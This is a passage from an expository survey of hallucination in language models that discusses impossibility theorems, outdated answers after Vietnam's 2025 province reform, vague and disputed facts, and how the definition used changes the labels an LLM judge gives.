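The theorem describes a limit in which facts become ever rarer among the plausible claims. Guo and Li conclude that avoiding false claims completely would take unlimited memory unless the model rejects everything. But the memory needed for any particular number of claims is finite, and it grows slowly as that number increases. An exact record of a million facts among a trillion claims takes about 21 bits per fact, or less than three megabytes. With half that memory, a model could record half of the facts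 exactly and reject everything else. A model with too little memory for an exact record must omit facts or accept false claims, and accepting false claims often takes less memory.

A model with billions of parameters has far more than three megabytes of memory, but Guo and Li reply that much less of it may be available for such facts, because training discourages pure memorisation and prioritises language and reasoning. They tested the theory by training very small models on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings scored as high as the true ones, and the models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. They also took Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and trained it further on 10,000 made-up ID numbers or real book numbers. These runs came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. The results support the theory for random lists, but neither test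 shows how much memory a large model devotes to facts about people.

The theory also gives a reason to let models look things up, because a database provides memory outside the model.

### Properties that cannot hold together

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves results of another kind, about how the parts of a model combine their knowledge. He treats the parts, such as attention heads, as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

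- The parts report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer expresses no more confidence than their knowledge supports.
- Every relevant part takes part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can guarantee all four when a question makes the parts compete over a fact they all hold. This version of the theorem assumes that knowledge is divided cleanly among independent parts, and it relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which states that a system that gets truthful reports and makes the best decision cannot, in general, also balance the payments it makes and receives.

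In another version of the theorem, which has no auction, the parts give probabilities for the next word. The theorem applies if they disagree about the probability of the word that actually came next, and it rests on Jensen's inequality. For example, if one part gives that word a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, their average is 0.5, which has a logarithmic loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The average of their separate losses is 0.92. The combined prediction therefore scores better than its parts do on average, and Karpowicz treats the difference as confidence that the parts did not supply. There would be no difference if both parts had given the word a probability of 0.5.

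A final version concerns how a transformer, the usual design of language models, adds up the contributions of its parts. Under Karpowicz's accounting, there is always a difference. He notes that dividing the model differently changes the size of this difference without changing the model's output, so the difference can't show whether an answer is wrong. He also says the theorem doesn't prove that any output is false, because the extra confidence may accompany a correct guess.

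His own example shows how far this is from the everyday meaning of hallucination. A user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model has information that they were discussing trade but none about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it does not have information about the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the information the model has, and objects only that users may find it unsatisfying. The model can therefore avoid hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

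Karpowicz is more optimistic about checking whether a supplied body of evidence supports an answer. This requires only the answer and the evidence, and a program can do it under certain conditions. Karpowicz contrasts this with *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where the detector has to learn what is true from examples. Such detection is impossible if all the examples are correct statements, but possible if experts add false statements and label them.

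### What each result holds fixed

Except for Karpowicz's theorem, all these results require a truth that stays the same while the model learns and while someone judges its output.

| Result | What makes an output a hallucination | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan; Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas | It is not in the true language | The true language |
| Kalai and Vempala; Das and Srivastava | The source of the training text would never state it | The source and how often it states each claim |
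| Kalai and colleagues | It is in the set of errors | The division into valid strings and errors |
| Guo and Li | It is not on the list of facts, but the model gives it a high score | The list of facts |
| Karpowicz | It expresses more confidence than the model's parts supply | The division into parts and the method of accounting |

Kalai and Vempala define truth as whatever the source of the training text could state. Das and Srivastava point out that this setting has no notion of truth based on meaning. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination, and an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact. This definition is closer to those based on support than to factuality, although the bound on the hallucination rate would be the same if the list of facts came from elsewhere.

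Kalai and colleagues also assume that whether a reply is valid depends only on the prompt and the reply. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The same reply could be right for one user and wrong for another, which their definition does not allow.

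## Whether truth is fixed and agreed

The reply about phones was right for one user and wrong for another. Truth can also depend on the date, on what a word covers and on whose opinion counts, and the theorems described so far leave all of this out.

### Answers that change

Suzuki and colleagues say they can treat their map of acceptable outputs as fixed only by ignoring how acceptable answers change from one era to another. Bowen Xu does not count outdated knowledge as hallucination, and gives the example of someone who has learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, although it is now Beijing.

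To include change, let f(s, t) be the correct output for input s at time t. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat facts about who holds an office in this way, with a start date and an end date for each holder. Now suppose that the correct answer to s differs between two times, t₁ and t₂, and that neither the date nor any new information reaches the model. Then the model is wrong at one of those times:

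1. The model receives the same input in the same state at both times, so it gives the same output a.
2. The correct outputs f(s, t₁) and f(s, t₂) are different.
3. The output a therefore differs from at least one of them.

Vietnam had 63 provinces (counting its largest cities) on 30 June 2025 and 34 the next day. A model that always gives the same number is wrong on at least one of those dates. Allowing several acceptable answers helps only if some answer is acceptable on both. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If a model is right with probability p in June, it is right with probability at most 1 − p in July, so its two error probabilities add up to at least 1.

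The proof does not depend on computability. It uses one question and two dates, so it still holds if the length of questions is limited, and a model that could solve the halting problem would fail in the same way. Unlike Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues, it also concerns the actual truth, because Vietnam did merge its provinces.

However, the proof guarantees an error at only one of two times, and perhaps nobody asks the question then. A model that learned the new number before its release and goes out of service before the next reform never gives the wrong one. How often users see outdated answers depends on how quickly answers change and how often developers update their models. If a share c of the questions people ask have different answers on two dates, a model that is given neither the date nor any news has an average error rate of at least c/2 across those dates.

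The same proof works for anything else that affects the correct answer but is not given to the model. If two countries have different legal speed limits and a user asks for the limit without naming the country, any single number is wrong in at least one of them.

### Adding a date to the question or the answer

One way to handle answers that change over time is to include the date in the input. Let g be the function that takes a question s and a date t and returns the answer for that date, so that g(s, t) = f(s, t). The value of g for a given question and date never changes, so g is an ordinary truth function and the earlier theorems apply to it.

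A date is enough only when the answer changes predictably. For example, a model that knows someone's date of birth can calculate their age on any given date. For other changes, the model also needs to know what happened. Suppose a model's training data end in May 2025 and a user asks for the number of provinces "as of July 2025". The reform could pass or fail after the same events up to May. The model gives the same answer in both cases, so a plain number is wrong in one of them.

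The other way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to put the date in the answer. "As of May 2025, Vietnam had 63 provinces" is true whenever the model says it. If any true statement on the subject is acceptable, this reply stays acceptable and the proof no longer works. Unlike "I don't know", it also tells the user something. But the model has to know how old its information is, and the reply becomes less useful with age. If an evaluator requires the current number, no model without recent information can be sure of meeting the standard.

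Sometimes the user needs the dated answer. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) points out that when an amendment replaces a rule from a certain date, the old rule remains correct for the period before it. A lawyer whose client had an accident in that period needs the old rule.

### How models handle facts that have changed

Phan and Nguyen (2026) used the Vietnamese reform to test 67 models in *ViAdminShift*. The reform merged 52 of the 63 provinces into 23 new ones and left 11 alone, so they could compare places that had changed province with places that had not. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards (the smallest administrative units) when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed.

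Most of those 20 models still gave outdated answers to plain questions. When a question named a ward by its old address and asked which province it was in, 14 of them gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Starting the question with "As of" and a recent month raised this share to as much as 100%, so the models had the new information but did not use it without a date.

The position of the date also mattered. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen tried this on 80 questions that left out the old province:

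| What the model received | Share of answers giving only the old province |
|---|---|
| Today's date in the system prompt, reasoning off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| "As of" and a date in the question, reasoning off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other |
| "As of" and a date in the question, reasoning on | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for the other |

Access to a calendar was no substitute for a date in the question. When the researchers offered six models a tool that returns the current date, without telling them to use it, five never called it. The sixth called it for 29% of the questions and still gave the old province each time. Putting a date in the question also caused some errors, as Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some wards to a neighbouring province although nothing about their province had changed.

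These figures come from one reform in one language, and the researchers designed the tests of date position after seeing their main results. They also point out that a question naming an abolished district could literally be about the old map, in which case the old province is a correct answer. So it can be unclear what time a question is about even when the date is known.

Some models gave both answers. Claude Fable 5.1 typically named the old province and then explained the change. Its answers to plain questions included the new province 86% of the time, but gave it alone only 2% of the time. If the truth is a single string, almost all of these answers count as hallucinations, even though a reader would learn the right province from most of them.

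Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found a milder form of the same problem in four small models that had only been pretrained. Their 8,746 questions ask who holds a post, such as head of state or chief executive, that has had more than one holder. Among the questions where a model could produce the newer name when given a date, it preferred the older name in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases when no date was given. Adding the date corrected 61% to 81% of these cases.

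Outdated answers can make up a large share of errors. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. Its July 2026 run produced 571 wrong answers, of which 153 could be classified. Of those, 66% gave an Australian rule that a newer one had replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appears in no rule. The proportions could be quite different among the unclassified answers. A truth function for present-day Australia counts all 153 as errors. Bowen Xu's definition excludes the replaced rules, and a definition limited to invention counts only about 12%. When the models could search the web, their accuracy rose to between 84% and 95%, even on questions where the easiest rule to find online was outdated or foreign.

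Elbadry and colleagues separate stale recall, in which a model names someone who used to hold a post, from confabulation, in which it names someone who never did. A simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations distinguished the two with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 across six models. Another classifier predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's training, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95. It presumably detects signs that a fact is likely to have changed, for example that football clubs often replace their coaches. It cannot detect the change itself, because two histories that are the same up to the end of training produce the same model. The classifier could help a model decide when to date its answer, but it would not supply the current answer.

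Factuality tests also go out of date. *Time Present and Time Past* cites a finding that fixed benchmarks unfairly penalise models with newer information. The answer key serves as the truth function but reflects what was true when it was written, so a model can be counted as hallucinating because its information is more recent.

### Vague and ambiguous words

A fixed date does not settle every question, because words can be unclear. Ehud Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) collects cases from research on computer-generated text. In one, a text describes a tourist attraction 10 km away as "close". In another, a basketball report contains the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Readers disagreed about whether this was a hallucination, because some take "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two.

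The word "frontcourt" has two exact meanings. Suppose a team scores 110 points, with 26 from the centre, 24 from the power forward and 20 from the small forward. Under the three-player meaning, the frontcourt scored 70 points, which is most of the total. Under the two-player meaning, it scored 50, which is less than half. If the model does not know which meaning the reader has in mind, the proof about changing answers applies, with the two meanings in place of the two dates. The model can avoid the problem in a similar way, by writing "The centre and the two forwards scored 70 of the 110 points", which is true for both readers.

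Vague words such as "close" are harder to deal with because they have no exact meanings to choose between. A truth function must classify every distance as either close or not close. If it classifies 1 km as close and 1,000 km as not close, then at some distance in between, adding one metre must change the answer from close to not close. Nobody who uses the word has such an exact cutoff in mind.

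Vagueness alone does not make hallucination inevitable. The rules "close means at most d metres", for d = 0, 1, 2 and so on, can be listed, so by Theorem E3 of Xu and colleagues some model can learn whichever rule the evaluator uses. However, the model then learns how the evaluator uses the word "close" rather than a fact about distances.

An acceptable-output map can avoid the arbitrary boundary by accepting both "yes" and "no" in borderline cases, or by accepting only what is true on every reasonable boundary. Suppose reasonable boundaries for "close" run from 5 km to 20 km. Under the second option, "close" is right at 2 km and wrong at 50 km, and at 10 km neither "close" nor "not close" is acceptable. But "10 km away" is acceptable whatever the boundary, so a model that can give the correct distance can always avoid the vague word.

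Liu and colleagues recommend marking a claim as unknown or ambiguous when it cannot be evaluated, which keeps it from counting as a hallucination. The drawback is that a model could then lower its hallucination count by making vague claims such as "The hotel is conveniently located," which would rarely be marked false, wherever the hotel is.

Reiter proposes counting a statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if it is literally true. His example is a report that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that "Isaiah Thomas added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. On this view, whether a statement is a hallucination depends on the reader, since somebody who knows which team Thomas played for is not misled. A truth function that takes only the question and the reply cannot account for what the reader knows.

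He also reports a case in which an error can be identified without knowing the truth. One medical summary said both that a patient had no family history of bowel problems and that the patient's father had had colon cancer. At least one of these statements is false under every admissible truth.

### Four rules for disputed answers

People sometimes disagree about the facts even when the words are clear enough. Most reference books list the Nile as the longest river in the world, but some researchers say it is the Amazon. The result depends partly on which spring counts as a river's source and where the river ends. In such cases, a definition of hallucination needs a rule for combining the two sides' opinions.

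| Rule | Acceptable answers to "Which river is the longest?" | Effect on the impossibility argument |
|---|---|---|
| Accept what any side accepts | "The Nile" and "the Amazon" | Weaker, because the construction has fewer answers to rule out |
| Accept only what all sides accept | Neither name alone | If nothing is left, every model hallucinates by definition |
| Follow the majority or a named authority | "The Nile", if most reference books decide | Unchanged, because there is one truth function again |
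| Attribute each claim to whoever holds it | "Most reference books say the Nile, but some researchers say the Amazon" | Applies to claims about who says what |

If we accept what any side accepts, a model may name the Nile as the longest river on Monday and the Amazon on Tuesday without making a mistake. When a yes-or-no question has a defender on each side, neither "yes" nor "no" can be wrong, so the diagonal construction has to use other questions. If a program can reproduce one side's answers to every question, it is a selector for the combined map, and no impossibility remains. The rule also needs a limit on who counts as a side, since otherwise one person who believes that the Earth is flat makes "flat" acceptable.

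Requiring everyone's agreement has the opposite effect. If one side accepts only "the Nile" and the other only "the Amazon", the set of acceptable answers F(s) is empty, a case Suzuki and colleagues exclude from their theory. Any model or human expert would hallucinate on that question.

The set of answers that both sides accept is empty only if the definition also excludes cautious replies. In the dispute over the longest river, both sides could accept "Either the Nile or the Amazon, depending on how you measure", which is true whichever side is right. It is more informative than "I don't know" because it rules out every other river.

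Following a majority gives one answer to each question, but the answers may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts agree that the Amazon is the longest river exactly when a certain stream is its source (A) and a certain channel is part of it (B).

| | Claim A | Claim B | Is the Amazon longest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
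| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each expert's answers are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. A model that accepts the experts' shared rule and reasons correctly must disagree with the majority on at least one of the three questions. The definition therefore makes hallucination unavoidable for any such model, even with only three questions and no limits on what can be computed.

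Naming an authority is a conflict policy in the sense of Liu and colleagues, and it avoids the dilemma if the authority is consistent. "Hallucination" then means disagreement with the authority, and the authority may be wrong or may change over time.

Attributing an opinion, like dating an answer, adds to the reply what its truth depends on. Both sides of a dispute can accept a correct account of who believes what. But the model then has to know who believes what, and it can invent a researcher or an opinion just as it can invent a citation. If the opinions of obscure researchers are arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound applies to them. Very general attributions such as "Some people say the Nile" are nearly always true, so a strict definition would have to exclude them along with other empty replies.

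### How labels depend on the definition and the judge

These choices also affect tests of hallucination in practice. Researchers who develop detection methods need correctly labeled answers. They often have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, then let a program or a language model decide which answers are hallucinations. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this labeling method in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three small models each answer the same 300 questions from three datasets, for a total of 900 answers.

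They compared two definitions of hallucination. Reference faithfulness treats the reference answer as the source. Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination only if a claim in it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. Suppose the question asks for the colour of a clear sky and the reference answer is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. "Blue" passes both, and "I am not sure" is not a hallucination under the second.

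One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271, or 90.3%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, whose questions concern common misconceptions, at 85.9% with a κ of 0.69. The researchers warn that the differences between datasets are uncertain because each sample is small.

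Seven language models then judged the same answers under each definition. The table shows how many answers four of these judges called hallucinations, out of 300 written by the model Mistral-7B. These totals follow from the error counts in the paper. The first annotator called 153 of the 300 hallucinations.

| Judge | Told to use reference faithfulness | Told to use factual correctness | κ with the annotator, before and after |
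|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 297 | 176 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 268 | 161 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 163 | 157 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 175 | 38 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

When the researchers changed the definition in its instructions, GPT-5.4 went from calling almost every answer a hallucination to calling just over half of them hallucinations. They also rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to separate the effect of the definition from the effects of layout and level of detail, and found that the definition made the difference. Judges wrongly called correct answers hallucinations mainly because the answers contained extra information. Removing it reduced the share of correct answers judged this way from 52.9% to 23.2%.

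Judges given the same faithfulness instructions also disagreed. GPT-5.4 labeled 297 answers as hallucinations, and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 163. GPT-5.4's labels are mistakes only if the aim is to judge factual correctness. Both judges were told to reject unsupported claims and not to use outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4 may have followed these instructions more literally. A clear definition does not help every judge, since Llama-3-8B did worse with the factual definition and missed most of the hallucinations.

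The researchers acknowledge limits in the study. The reference labels come from one person, the questions are in English, and nobody recorded how often the annotators had to look beyond the reference answers. The researchers also collected no human labels for reference faithfulness, so they could not measure how well the judges apply that definition.

### How many questions are disputed

Defenders of a fixed truth function can reply that most factual questions are settled. Nobody seriously disputes the year the Titanic sank or the product of 17 and 24, and a theory can leave out hard cases such as which river is longest. Agreement between annotators gives this some support. Valjakka and colleagues found 90.3% agreement, and Phan and Nguyen agreed on 97% of the 200 answers about Vietnamese provinces that they labelled independently.

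But researchers chose these questions because they have short, checkable answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) counts a question as time-sensitive only if it has a verifiable answer that can change, which leaves out matters of opinion and questions that depend on local context. This filter is sensible for studying change, but it excludes many disputed questions from the count.

Disagreement between annotators is also a poor measure of whether an answer is disputed. Two people may disagree because one made a mistake, and they may agree on a disputed question because they read the same encyclopedia. The 29 disagreements that Valjakka and colleagues found could therefore overstate or understate the number of disputed answers.

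The size of the disputed share matters most under the rule that every side must agree. If a random question has no acceptable answer with probability q, every model hallucinates at a rate of at least q, however much data it trains on. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem that training can make hallucination as rare as one likes does not apply here, because it assumes that every question has at least one acceptable answer. Under the other rules, the disputed share need not create such a minimum.

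To estimate the share, researchers would need a random sample of the questions people really ask, with the date and place of each. Several qualified people with different backgrounds would answer them independently, give their sources, and then see one another's evidence. If they still disagreed, the researchers could record whether the cause was an unclear word, a missing date or a genuine dispute. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) does something similar for change, labelling 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and whether that frequency depends on context. A count of disputed questions should also weight each one by how often people ask it, because a rare question adds little to the hallucination rate.
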